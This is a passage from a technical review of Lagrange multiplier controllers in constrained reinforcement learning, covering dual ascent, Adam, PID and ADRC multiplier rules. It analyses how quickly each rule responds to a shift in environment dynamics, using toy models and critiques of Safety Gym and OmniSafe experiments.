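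The dynamics in these tests did not change, so the underestimation was a bias, not a delay. A shift that raises costs would add an error in the same direction, because costs in the old data are lower. Wu and colleagues counter the bias by training several cost critics and using their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This may help less after a shift, because critics trained on the same old data can all give nearly the same outdated estimate.

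OmniSafe's SAC-Lag updates λ using the logged cost of actual episodes, and only the policy update uses the critic. A stale critic therefore cannot directly move λ in the wrong direction, but it can still lead the policy to respond badly to a correct λ.

### How Adam changes the multiplier's speed

Many programs do not update λ by plain dual ascent. The comments in OmniSafe's multiplier code give the dual ascent formula, but the code passes the excess cost to whichever optimiser the user selects. SafePO's documentation specifies Adam with a learning rate of 0.035, a starting λ of 0.001 and a cost limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming used the same optimiser, learning rate and limit for their PPO-Lag runs in OmniSafe. Because these setups use Adam, their learning rate of 0.035 is not the integral gain K_I.

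Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. For λ, the gradient is the excess cost, up to its sign. At the first update the averages cover only one gradient, x, so after a standard correction for their starting at zero, m/√v is x/|x|, which is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the violation. In the logs of Tetteh and Fleming, two runs began with violations of 45.45 and 150.40, and λ went from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. Dual ascent with K_I = 0.035 would have raised it by 1.6 and 5.3.

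Later steps vary more in size, but λ never changed by more than 0.046 per update in their runs at this learning rate. At that speed, the rise from 4 to 6 in the cheetah example takes at least 44 updates, or 880,000 time steps in batches of 20,000. Unlike with dual ascent, the lag is nearly as long for a severe violation as for a mild one, so the total violation grows with severity.

Through the running average v, costs from hundreds of updates ago also affect Adam's step size at the usual decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v. Suppose two agents' costs jump to 20 above the limit after 100 updates. Before the jump, the first agent's cost stayed within about 5 of the limit, while the second's exceeded it by 100 for the first 20 updates. Twenty updates after the jump, λ rises by about 0.065 per update for the first agent and about 0.015 for the second. Agents that start training with large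 violations may therefore respond slowly to a much later shift.

Adam does not eliminate oscillation either. Sohrabi and colleagues tested several optimisers for the multipliers on a small classification problem where the multipliers' best values were known. Even with the best settings they found in a search, neither Adam nor gradient ascent with momentum converged to those values in 5,000 steps. Momentum repeats part of each previous step, so compared with dual ascent it raises λ more while a violation is shrinking and less while it is growing. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest that this causes the overshoot. Adam's running average m is also a form of momentum.

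### Reward scale

Rescaling the reward changes how far λ has to move, although it does not add a delay. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy within the limit unchanged but makes λ* ten times as large, because the penalty has to offset a larger gain. For the repaired cheetah, λ would have to rise from 40 to 60 instead of from 4 to 6. With K_I = 0.01, the net violation would be 2,000 instead of 200.

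Stooke and colleagues tested this on a task in which a simple robot moves past hazards to reach a series of goals, with a cost limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 without changing the controller's settings, and learning differed greatly among the three. At a scale of 10, the agent behaved as if the controller's gains had been divided by 10, and λ had not settled when training ended.

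Their correction multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

which the program recalculates at every update. Reward and cost then have equal influence on the policy at λ = 1, whatever their units. With this correction, the learning curves at all three scales were nearly identical.

The ratio might also shorten the lag after a dynamics shift. At an optimum where the limit binds, the gradients of the return and the penalty cancel, so ∇J = λ*∇J_C and β equals λ*. The corrected multiplier can then stay near 1 before and after the shift, because β changes instead. This holds exactly only at the optimum, and noisy gradients or stale critics would distort β before then. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost can change considerably within a training run, but they tested constant reward scales, not a sudden change in dynamics. Dividing each action's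 estimated benefit by the spread of these estimates across the batch, as Tetteh and Fleming did, also removes a constant reward scale.

### What each delay leaves in the logs

Telling the delays apart requires the cost of individual episodes, the value of λ and the cost critic's error. OmniSafe logs λ, the smoothed cost and the critic's average prediction. That prediction is not directly comparable with an episode's cost, because it gives later steps less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, a correct critic predicts about 2.5 for a cheetah that speeds for 25 evenly spread steps out of 1,000. Running new test episodes with the current policy, as Wu and colleagues did, gives a proper comparison.

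The table lists the traces to expect after a shift that raises λ*. These are predictions based on how the algorithms work, and none of the experiments described in this section changed the dynamics during training.

| Cause | Episode cost | λ | Error of the cost critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier lag, dual ascent | Above the limit while λ is too low | Rises fastest when the excess is largest | Small |
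| Multiplier lag, Adam | Above the limit while λ is too low | Rises at a similar pace for small and large excesses | Small |
| Measurement delay | Jumps at once, while the smoothed cost climbs over several updates | Starts late and keeps rising after new episodes are back within the limit | Small |
| Policy lag | Still above the limit after λ has reached its new value | Overshoots | Small |
| Stale cost critic | Falls slowly, or not at all, as λ rises | Rises, but may stall or fall if the program takes the cost from the critic | Jumps at the shift, then shrinks with training |
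| Old replay data | As for a stale critic | As for a stale critic | Shrinks only as new data replace the old |

Several of these delays usually occur together, and a policy that has forgotten safe behaviour can produce the same trace as policy lag. The new λ* is also unknown until λ settles, so multiplier lag and policy lag may be impossible to distinguish while the violation lasts.

Even when cost falls back to its limit, the fall can be misleading. On the racing task, Tetteh and Fleming found that no agent completed a stage of the route in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of agents, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled, so the agents with lower costs were largely those that moved less. After a shift in dynamics, a falling cost may likewise mean that the agent has almost stopped moving, which only the return or the distance travelled would show.

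## PID-controlled multipliers

With dual ascent, λ is still close to its old value when the cost peaks after a shift, because violations have to add up before λ can rise. Stooke and colleagues update λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, so that λ also responds directly to the current violation and to the latest rise in cost. OmniSafe offers PPO with this controller as CPPO-PID.

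### The update rule

The controller stores a running total I and the previous cost J_prev, both initially zero. The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. After each batch, the program measures the cost J_C and computes:

1. Δ = J_C − d
2. ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is dual ascent. The maximum in line 2 makes the derivative term respond only to rises in cost, so it doesn't oppose a fall in cost. The maximum in line 3 prevents a long safe period from driving the total below zero. Line 4 also needs a maximum, because Δ is negative when cost is below the limit and can outweigh the other terms.

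Line 4 recomputes λ each time instead of adding to its old value. The comments in OmniSafe's code give a formula that adds to the old value, but the code itself follows line 4. With the formula in the comments, the proportional term would accumulate, making it a second integral term.

The policy then moves along the rescaled gradient

(∇J − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ).

The division keeps a large λ from producing very large policy steps and destabilising learning. It also makes the reward and cost weights add up to one. The cost has 60% of the weight at λ = 1.5, 78% at λ = 3.5 and 96% at λ = 21.5, so raising an already large λ changes little. OmniSafe uses the same rescaling in PPO-Lag.

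### The first updates after a jump in cost

Suppose the cost has been at its limit of 25 and jumps to 45, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. At the first update, the proportional term raises λ by 2, the derivative term by another 2 and the integral term by 0.2. If the cost is still 45 at the second update, the derivative term returns to zero because the cost has not risen further. The proportional term still contributes 2, and the integral term now contributes 0.4. The integral term takes ten updates at this cost to reach 2, the amount the proportional term contributed at the first update. In general, the proportional term adds as much to λ as K_P/K_I updates of dual ascent would at the current violation.

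The two terms behave differently once the cost starts to fall. Leaving out the derivative term, λ changes from one update to the next by

K_I·Δ + K_P·(change in Δ).

If the violation is shrinking fast enough, the second part outweighs the first and λ falls while the cost is still above the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues describe the same pattern for a closely related rule. When the violation is large, λ rises faster than under dual ascent, and it starts to fall when the constraint is nearly met.

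The derivative term can also act before any violation occurs. Suppose λ is zero because the limit did not bind, and the cost is rising by 2 per update. At a cost of 20, the proportional term contributes −0.5, so λ becomes positive only if K_D is above 0.25. The K_D needed for an early warning therefore depends on K_P.

### Where the damping comes from

Platt and Barr's equations explain why the proportional term reduces oscillation. In their notation, f is the negative of the return and g is the excess cost, and the policy parameters follow θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g. Stooke and colleagues replace λ̇ = αg by

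λ̇ = αg + βġ,

where α plays the part of K_I and β that of K_P. The chain rule gives ġ = ∇gᵀθ̇. Differentiating the equation for θ̇ again produces a term −λ̇∇g, which now has two parts, −αg∇g and −β∇g∇gᵀθ̇. The second is proportional to the velocity θ̇, so it joins the friction:

θ̈ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)θ̇ + αg∇g = 0.

The added friction is never negative, because vᵀ∇g∇gᵀv = (∇gᵀv)² for any velocity v. The energy ½|θ̇|² + ½αg² now changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇ − βġ². The proportional term therefore removes energy whenever the cost is changing and has no effect on policy movements that don't change the cost. The resting point is the same as before, since g and ġ are both zero there.

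A quadratic penalty ½cg² in the objective has a similar effect, but its friction contains a further term, cg∇²g, which can be negative. Under the rule of Stooke and colleagues, the same term is part of the matrix A, because A contains λ∇²g and λ includes βg. The absence of a separate term therefore does not seem to be a real advantage of their rule, although they count it as one. With β = c the two methods give identical equations. They differ in practice mainly below the limit, where a one-sided penalty switches off while the proportional term continues to lower λ.

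For the derivative term, the update is λ̇ = αg + γg̈, and the same steps give

(E + γ∇g∇gᵀ)θ̈ + Aθ̇ + (αg + γθ̇ᵀ∇²gθ̇)∇g = 0,

where E is the identity matrix. The factor in front of θ̈ acts like extra mass in the direction in which the cost changes. A heavier body gains speed more slowly, but the existing friction also takes longer to stop it. The last term depends on the curvature of the cost and can push either way. Stooke and colleagues say that the term makes the controller predictive but possibly unstable, and they leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

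### The toy model with a proportional term

In the toy model, λ* rises from 1.5 to 3.5 and the cost jumps to 20 above the limit. Cost changes by b = 10 per unit of λ, and the policy covers a fraction ρ = 0.1 of the remaining distance at each update. Let K_I stay at 0.01 and add K_P = 0.1. (The model adds each violation to the total one update later than the algorithm does.)

The proportional term immediately adds 0.1 × 20 = 2, raising λ to 3.5. The excess then shrinks by a tenth per update, reaching 20·0.9ᵏ after k updates. The proportional term shrinks by exactly as much as the integral term grows, so λ stays at 3.5. This eliminates the multiplier lag and leaves only policy lag. After 12 updates the excess is 5.6, compared with 11 under dual ascent, and it never becomes negative.

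The net violation is still 200, because K_I is the only one of the three gains that enters the accounting identity. The gross violation falls from 284 to 200, the lowest value possible at this K_I.

To reduce the violation further, a designer has to raise K_I, and the proportional term makes this easier. The model now oscillates only if

K_I·b > ρ(1 + bK_P)²/4.

At K_P = 0.1 the right-hand side is four times what it is at K_P = 0, so K_I can be four times as high without oscillation. Here are some other settings:

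| K_P | K_I | Net violation | Gross violation | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 200 | 284 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 21.50 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 100 | 229 | 5.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 126 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 22 | 35 | 11.50 |

Raising K_P alone can leave the total excess cost unchanged while spreading it over a much longer time. At K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the cost falls to the limit in a single update but climbs back to 1.8 above it at the next. The excess soon drops to about 1.6, then takes some 75 updates to halve. With both gains raised, as in the last row, the gross violation is less than a sixth of the lowest that dual ascent achieved in this model.

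These figures overstate how well the controller would work in practice. The perfect response in the second row requires K_P = 1/b and K_I = ρ/b, but nobody knows b or ρ before training. The model also has no noise and lets the policy follow λ however far λ jumps, whereas PPO restricts each policy change.

### Noise

An agent's measured cost varies from batch to batch even if its policy does not change. If a measurement is 5 too high, dual ascent with K_I = 0.01 raises λ by 0.05. For the same error, a proportional gain of 0.1 raises λ by 0.5, and a gain of 0.5 raises it by 2.5. The derivative term responds to the difference between two noisy measurements. Because it ignores decreases in cost, noise pushes λ up on average.

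Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms. For the proportional term, they used a moving average that gave each new measurement a weight of 5%. For the derivative term, they used a weight of 10% and compared the average with its value 15 updates earlier. The integral term needed no smoothing because adding up many measurements already averages out their errors.

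Smoothing delays the measurement, which weakens the proportional term's fast response. With a smoothing weight of 5% in the toy model, the proportional term adds only 0.1 to λ at the first update, instead of 2. The cost reaches the limit after 19 updates and then drops to 3.1 below it, almost as far as the 3.9 under dual ascent. The gross violation is roughly 245, about halfway between the unsmoothed controller and dual ascent. How much this matters depends on the speed of the system. The smoothing averages over about 20 updates, which is long in a model that settles within 60 but short in one that oscillates for hundreds. The main training runs of Stooke and colleagues lasted 40 million time steps, or about 3,000 updates.

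### The Safety Gym experiments

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. Robots in Safety Gym earn rewards by reaching goals or pressing buttons in an arena with hazards, and incur a cost when they touch a hazard.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tested dual ascent with K_I = 0.01 on DoggoButton1, a button task for a four-legged robot, at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Cost and return oscillated. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

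In DoggoGoal2, the same robot's goal task, dual ascent lost reward once K_I was high enough to stop the oscillations. Stooke and colleagues repeated this sweep over K_I with a proportional term, using four runs per setting. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for every K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The controller reached combinations of high return and low gross violation that dual ascent did not achieve at any K_I. In three other environments, the proportional term also lowered gross violation for K_I below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

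In DoggoButton1, dual ascent with K_I = 0.1 made λ swing between extremes. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, most of the oscillation disappeared here too. λ stayed fairly steady, and the agent could learn about reward at every update.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same environment, whether added to dual ascent or to the proportional-integral controller. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit from below, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

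Stooke and colleagues never changed the environment's dynamics in these experiments. The closest they came was raising the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in one environment and from 50 to 100 in another. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually to its new limit and overshoot it less. But a looser limit lowers λ*, so this test resembles the milder kind of shift, in which the agent starts out too cautious. The start of training is more like a harmful shift in that λ has to rise from zero to λ*, but an untrained agent has no learned behavior to undo and no critics trained on other dynamics. Researchers later ran CPPO-PID under changing dynamics.

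### A comparison without a clear winner

Later evidence is less favourable. The first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID on four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six training runs per method. It measured how often the cost exceeded the limit after first coming down to it. CPPO-PID reduced this share from 44.7% to 17.3% on Circle1 and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push1, but was slightly worse on Button1, with 26.6% against 24.4%. On Goal1, its cost never came down to the limit. The measure favours slow controllers because it leaves out every violation before the cost first reaches the limit.

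The March 2026 version covers eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting, and again neither method is consistently better. In the most striking result, on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, dual ascent ended at a cost of 9.06 and the PID controller at 27.47, nearly three times the limit.

The gains are a plausible cause. Spoor and colleagues set K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. With these gains, the proportional term added only as much to λ as a single update of dual ascent, which was less than 0.002 when the limit was exceeded by 17.5. The controller was in effect dual ascent with a step size of 0.0001. PPO-Lag used a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times larger.

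The accounting identity shows how slow this is. In PointGoal1, λ started at 1.0 and λ* was 4.67. At K_I = 0.0001, raising λ by 3.67 requires a net violation of 36,700. The run lasted 35 million time steps, or 1,750 updates of 20,000 steps, so the cost would have had to average 21 above the limit for λ to reach λ* by the end. Plain dual ascent with a step size of 0.035 requires a net violation of about 105. If PPO-Lag used Adam, as many setups do, λ could reach λ* in about a hundred updates.

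The final training cost of 27.47 is consistent with a slow multiplier, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the cost fell gradually to 17.5 above the limit, λ must have risen to at least 4 by the end. In the same task, agents trained from the start at a constant λ of 2.31 ended at a cost of about 25, so a policy that had fully adapted to λ = 4 should have had a cost clearly below 25. Either the policy also lagged behind λ, or the cost was lower at some earlier stage and λ rose less than this calculation suggests.

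The results where the PID controller did well need similar caution. At the limit of 25, λ* lay within 0.3 of the starting value of 1.0 in five of the eight tasks. A controller that hardly moves λ will look stable if λ starts near λ*. After a dynamics shift, the old λ may be far from λ*, and the same gains would then leave the agent violating the constraint for a long time.

Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of gains. Their results support their conclusion that a PID controller does not work well without tuning, but are little evidence of what a well-tuned controller can do, since Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, thousands of times higher than theirs. FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, defaults to K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1.

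### Choosing the gains

Data from Spoor and colleagues also suggest why no single set of gains suits every task. In the toy model, a good value for K_P is 1/b, where b is the change in cost per unit of λ. The researchers report λ* at two cost limits, which gives a rough estimate of b.

| Task | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at limit 10 | Estimated b | 1/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 56 | 0.02 |
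| Goal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Button1 | 4.33 | 7.95 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| Push1 | 0.73 | 2.24 | 9.9 | 0.10 |

The suggested K_P differs by a factor of more than ten between Circle1 and Button1, even though the runs already corrected for reward scale. For Goal1, it is about 1,600 times the value Spoor and colleagues used. These estimates assume a straight line between two noisy points and ignore noise in the measured cost, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

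A dynamics shift changes b as well as λ*. For the invented cheetah, b is 12.5 before the repair and 8.3 after it, so K_P should rise from 0.08 to 0.12. This correction is small enough that gains tuned in the old environment would still work. They might not if b changed by as much as it differs between Circle1 and Button1. Some later methods adapt the gains during training.

Tuning may be less delicate when constraint violations are easy to measure. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car to follow another as closely as possible. The car had to keep a gap of more than 2 metres throughout a four-second window with a given probability. They estimated this probability from 4,096 simulated drives per update, so their measurements contained little noise. They set the required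 probability to 90% and varied K_P from 3.75 to 60 and K_I from 0.15 to 2.4. Average reward stayed within 7% of the best setting's, and the average probability of a safe drive lay between 88.2% and 91.6%. The highest K_P gave the lowest safety and by far the largest spread between runs, 6.6 percentage points, possibly because the proportional term was too strong.

### Cures for windup

A PID controller still contains an integral, so it can still wind up when no policy meets the limit. Once conditions improve, the proportional term lowers λ as soon as the cost drops below the limit, but the integral I falls only at its usual rate.

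OmniSafe's PID code includes a cap on λ, which Spoor and colleagues set to 100, but it takes effect only if two normalisation options are both switched off. Even when λ is capped, the integral term keeps growing. For the drone in a storm, cost stays 10 above its limit of 25, so with K_I = 0.01 the integral term grows from 6 to 306 over 3,000 updates. When the wind drops, the integral term can fall by at most 0.25 per update, so λ stays at 100 for at least another 800 updates. OmniSafe's dual ascent code prevents this delay by applying an upper bound to the stored multiplier itself.

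Peng and colleagues faced an extreme form of the problem. If the required probability of a safe drive is 99.9%, even a perfect policy exceeds it by only 0.001, so the running total of errors falls by at most 0.001 per update. A single update in which half the drives are unsafe adds about 0.5 to the total, which then takes about 500 updates to undo. They therefore use integral separation, which multiplies each error by a factor before adding it to the total: 1 for errors up to 0.05, 0.3 for errors between 0.05 and 0.2, and 0 for larger errors. Only the proportional term then responds to large violations.

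They tested this on five deliberately unsafe starting policies at the 99.9% requirement. Without separation, the total rose sharply and the car soon drove with perfect safety, but it then kept so far back that its reward remained poor. Separation removed this problem. In the main comparison, the full method met both the 90% and the 99.9% requirement without regular oscillations. A purely proportional rule met neither, with K_P at 12 or at 80. Dual ascent broadly met both, but it oscillated at 90% and earned less reward. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) mention that dual ascent performed very badly with the full method's K_I of 0.6, so they gave it a K_I of 18.

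Integral separation can make a temporary violation permanent after a dynamics shift. Suppose the total stops growing whenever the excess is above 5. In the toy model with K_P = 0.1, the excess starts at 20, and the proportional term alone brings it down to 10. It stays there because 10 is still above the threshold, so the total never starts to grow again. For the drone in the storm, the same threshold would be ideal, because the total would not grow at all and λ would return to 6 as soon as the wind dropped. The rule has the same effect on the total whether no policy can meet the limit or λ is merely too low. Slowing the total's growth during large violations, rather than stopping it, would keep the violation from becoming permanent but allow some windup.

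Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replace the running total with a weighted average of past errors:

I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

An average cannot exceed the largest error in it, so it cannot wind up. But it also cannot maintain the penalty once the cost settles at its limit, which is what makes integral control useful. Instead, the average and the penalty both decay to zero, so λ stays above zero only if the agent keeps violating the limit. In the toy model with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and λ* = 3.5, the cost would settle 16.7 above the limit.

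The paper also prints the rule in a second form, I ← I + w·max(0, Δ − I), which behaves differently because the integral term I can rise but never fall. This form can maintain a penalty when the cost is at its limit, but after a temporary shift the integral term would stay at its highest value permanently, and the agent could remain too cautious.

Zhang and colleagues compared three controllers on CarGoal1, a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. Proportional control alone earned little reward. A standard PID controller often exceeded the limit and earned erratic reward. The weighted version stayed within the limit and earned a good reward. However, their agent also samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This may keep the cost down even when the penalty is small, and could hide the lasting violation that a true weighted average would cause.

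## Controllers that estimate disturbances or act before the limit is crossed

A PID controller uses only the excess cost, its running total and its latest rise. Several papers from 2026 change the signal that drives the multiplier. One method estimates how much of the change in cost the multiplier does not explain. Others strengthen the penalty immediately, or while the cost is still below its limit. These methods may shorten the response to a change in dynamics, but none can predict one.

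### An observer for unexplained changes in cost

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering technique from the 1990s. It treats everything the controller has no model of as a single quantity, the disturbance, then estimates this quantity from measurements and cancels it. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ADRC to safe reinforcement learning in 2026, describe training with two equations. If x is the excess cost and v its rate of change per update, then

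ẋ = v

v̇ = f − λ

The multiplier slows the growth of cost, and f stands for all other influences on that growth, such as the policy's learning and sampling noise. (The main text adds λ where it should subtract it, and the appendix corrects the sign.) The model assumes that a unit of λ always has the same effect, so f also includes any difference between the assumed effect and the true one.

A component called the observer keeps an estimate f̂ and moves it towards f at a rate ω_o:

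df̂/dt = ω_o(f − f̂).

If f suddenly jumps, the estimate covers 63% of the jump in 1/ω_o updates. The observer therefore also lags, and a higher ω_o shortens this lag but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

The multiplier is then

λ = k₁(J_C − r) + k₂(v − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈,

where r is a target for the cost and k₁ and k₂ are gains. The first two terms pull the cost towards the target, and f̂ cancels the estimated disturbance.

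The target moves. It starts at the agent's initial cost and approaches the limit d along a smooth curve, so that a large initial excess does not set off a sudden, very strong penalty. If the cost starts A above the limit and is not yet changing, the path is

r(t) = d + A(1 + c·t)e^(−c·t),

where c sets the speed. With a limit of 25, an initial cost of 65 and c = 0.1, the target is about 54 after 10 updates, 33 after 30 and 27 after 50.

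This path permits violations early in training. The area between the path and the limit is 2A/c, or 800 in the example, so an agent that follows the path exactly accumulates a net violation of that amount. If an agent starts below the limit, its target instead rises gradually towards d, so it can face a penalty before it reaches the limit.

### How ADRC differs from PID control

Substituting the formula for λ into the observer's equation and integrating shows that f̂ is itself a sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms. The whole rule becomes a PID controller that follows r instead of d, plus the term −r̈, with gains

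K_P = k₁ + ω_o·k₂, K_I = ω_o·k₁, K_D = k₂ + ω_o.

With a constant ω_o and r = d, ADRC is therefore ordinary PID control. Zhang and colleagues also claim the converse, that PID control and dual ascent are special cases of ADRC, but this holds only if the gains k₁ and k₂ can be negative. Their theory requires both to be positive, and the formulas then produce only PID controllers in which K_P·K_D exceeds K_I. Dual ascent (K_P = K_D = 0) does not meet this condition, and neither does the PID controller in their experiments (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.01).

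ADRC thus adds the moving target and an automatic choice of ω_o to PID control. The program keeps ω_o above a stability bound that depends on how strongly f varies with the cost and the cost's rate of change. It estimates these two sensitivities from the observed costs. The estimate of the first, L₁, is the largest ratio so far of the change in the cost's acceleration to the change in the cost, so it never decreases.

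The bound can be very high. One of its conditions is ω_o > (L₁ − k₁)/k₂. With the experiments' gains of k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, ω_o must be above 90 if L₁ is 1. K_I is then at least 9, which is 900 times the PID controller's. Costs that fluctuate randomly around a constant level give a ratio above 1 at most updates, although smoothing them first would lower it. The paper does not report the values ω_o reached, so its results can't show whether ADRC did better because it estimated disturbances or because it used much higher gains.

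### Results with fixed dynamics

Zhang and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a car, a faster racecar and a legged "ant") on four tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each run lasted 4 million time steps, and they made five runs per setting. Their violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded 25. With PPO, four of the tasks gave these rates:

| Task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC | Average cost with ADRC |
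|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

On RacecarGoal, the standard deviations were 25.0 percentage points for PID and 21.6 for ADRC, so five runs of this one task don't show convincingly which has the lower rate. But with PPO, ADRC had a lower rate than PID in all 12 combinations of robot and task, which is unlikely to be luck. ADRC's advantage was less consistent with DDPG, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and PID had the lower rate in five of the 12 combinations.

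The violation rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent that averages exactly 25 meets its constraint but may still exceed 25 in half its episodes. Average cost is more informative. On RacecarGoal, it was 54.2 with dual ascent, 49.0 with PID and 30.1 with ADRC. ADRC was a large improvement, but its average cost during training was still over the limit.

In other experiments, ADRC kept the cost far below the limit, sometimes with a lower return. With TRPO, a close relative of PPO, a one-legged hopping robot had a return of 1,448 and an average cost of 24.4 under PID control, compared with 1,081 and 12.0 under ADRC. On the cheetah's speed-limit task, adding ADRC to the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues reduced the violation rate from 18.3% to zero and the average cost from 15.8 to 8.4. The return fell from 1,498 to 1,330, well within the variation between the three runs. A lower violation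 rate therefore partly reflects a larger margin below the limit, as well as faster correction.

Each ablation removes either the moving target or the automatic ω_o and keeps the other. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate was 33.1% for the full method, 79.3% for PID, and 54.1% and 65.4% for the two reduced versions. Two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which reduced version produced which figure. With TRPO on the same task, the automatic ω_o accounted for most of the gain. It alone lowered the rate from 44.6% to 31.7%, while the moving target alone lowered it only to 40.5%.

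These figures come without any measure of spread, and one of them differs widely between experiments. On CarButton with PPO, the full method violated the limit in 93.7% of episodes in the ablation but 50.2% in the main comparison. In another test, which varied the target's speed, the violation rate on RacecarGoal rose from about 34% at the slowest setting to 63% at the fastest. On CarPush, it ranged from 12% to 57% with no clear pattern.

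Zhang and colleagues also added noise while training a swimming robot. At the highest noise level, ADRC's violation rate was 24.0%, still below the 35.4% of a PID controller without added noise. However, average reward dropped from 35.7 to 12.4, so the results support the claim of robustness for safety but not for learning.

### What the ADRC theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues prove that ADRC's disturbance estimate, f̂, has a smaller error than an estimate from the integral term alone. They do not compare f̂ with a complete PID controller. Once the target has settled, fixed-gain ADRC is itself a PID controller, so no theorem could show that it beats every PID controller from then on.

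They also claim that ADRC has less phase lag than integral control, but the proof contains a mistake. The ratio of estimation error to disturbance is s/(s + ω_o), whose phase at frequency ω is arctan(ω_o/ω), not arctan(ω/ω_o) as the proof states. With the correct phases, the claimed inequality holds only when ω² is below k₁ − k₂². At the gains used in the experiments, it holds only for oscillations that take more than about 20 updates per cycle.

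A further result bounds the observer's long-run error by L_f/ω_o, where L_f is the fastest rate at which f may change. To justify a finite L_f, the paper argues that PPO and TRPO take small policy steps, so the cost can't change much between updates. The bound on this change is

2B√(2δ)/(1 − γ),

where B is the largest possible discounted cost, δ the size limit on a policy step and γ the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, with a cost of at most 1 per time step and δ = 0.02, this comes to 4,000, although the discounted cost itself can't exceed 100.

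More importantly, the argument compares two policies in the same environment, so it does not cover a change in dynamics. When the cheetah regains its leg, the cost of an unchanged policy jumps, and limiting policy steps does not prevent this. The experiments also keep the dynamics fixed. The "nonstationarity" that the paper says ADRC handles comes from the policy changing as it learns.

### The moving target after an unannounced shift

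Suppose the cheetah's dynamics shift after 500 updates. With c = 0.1, the target reached the limit hundreds of updates earlier, and the paper describes no way to restart it. The target's path therefore has no effect on the response, and any protection ADRC offers at this point comes from its gains. The accounting identity applies with K_I = ω_o·k₁, so at k₁ = 0.1, raising λ by 2 requires a net violation of 20/ω_o.

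Restarting the path could make the violation worse. If the shift raises the cost to 20 above the limit, a new path from there adds 2 × 20/0.1 = 400 to the net violation, twice the total under dual ascent with K_I = 0.01. The path also starts with the cost's current slope, so if the cost jumped by 20 in one update and the program took this as the slope, the target would first climb to about 89 above the limit. A gradual target makes sense for an untrained agent that has to explore, but a trained agent that has just become unsafe needs a quick correction.

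### Separating the stored multiplier from the applied one

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, distinguish between a stored multiplier u and the multiplier λ that the learner actually applies:

λ = max(0, u + ρx)

u ← u + β(λ − u)

The residual is λ − u. The stored value u moves only a fraction β of the way to the applied value λ, which keeps noise in x from accumulating in u. If u = 2, ρ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and the excess cost is 20, λ rises to 4 at once, while u rises only to 2.2.

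While λ is above zero, this is a proportional-integral controller with K_P = ρ and K_I = βρ. The numbers above give K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, the same gains that removed the multiplier lag in the toy model. The rule differs from a proportional-integral controller when the limit is slack. If u is zero and the cost is below the limit, the residual is zero, so noise has no effect. If the cost falls far enough that u + ρx is negative, λ drops to zero and u shrinks by a fraction β per update.

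This release starts too late to cure windup. For the drone whose multiplier wound up during a storm, with ρ = 0.1, u + ρx stays positive until u has fallen to 2.5. Until then, u falls no faster than it would under dual ascent.

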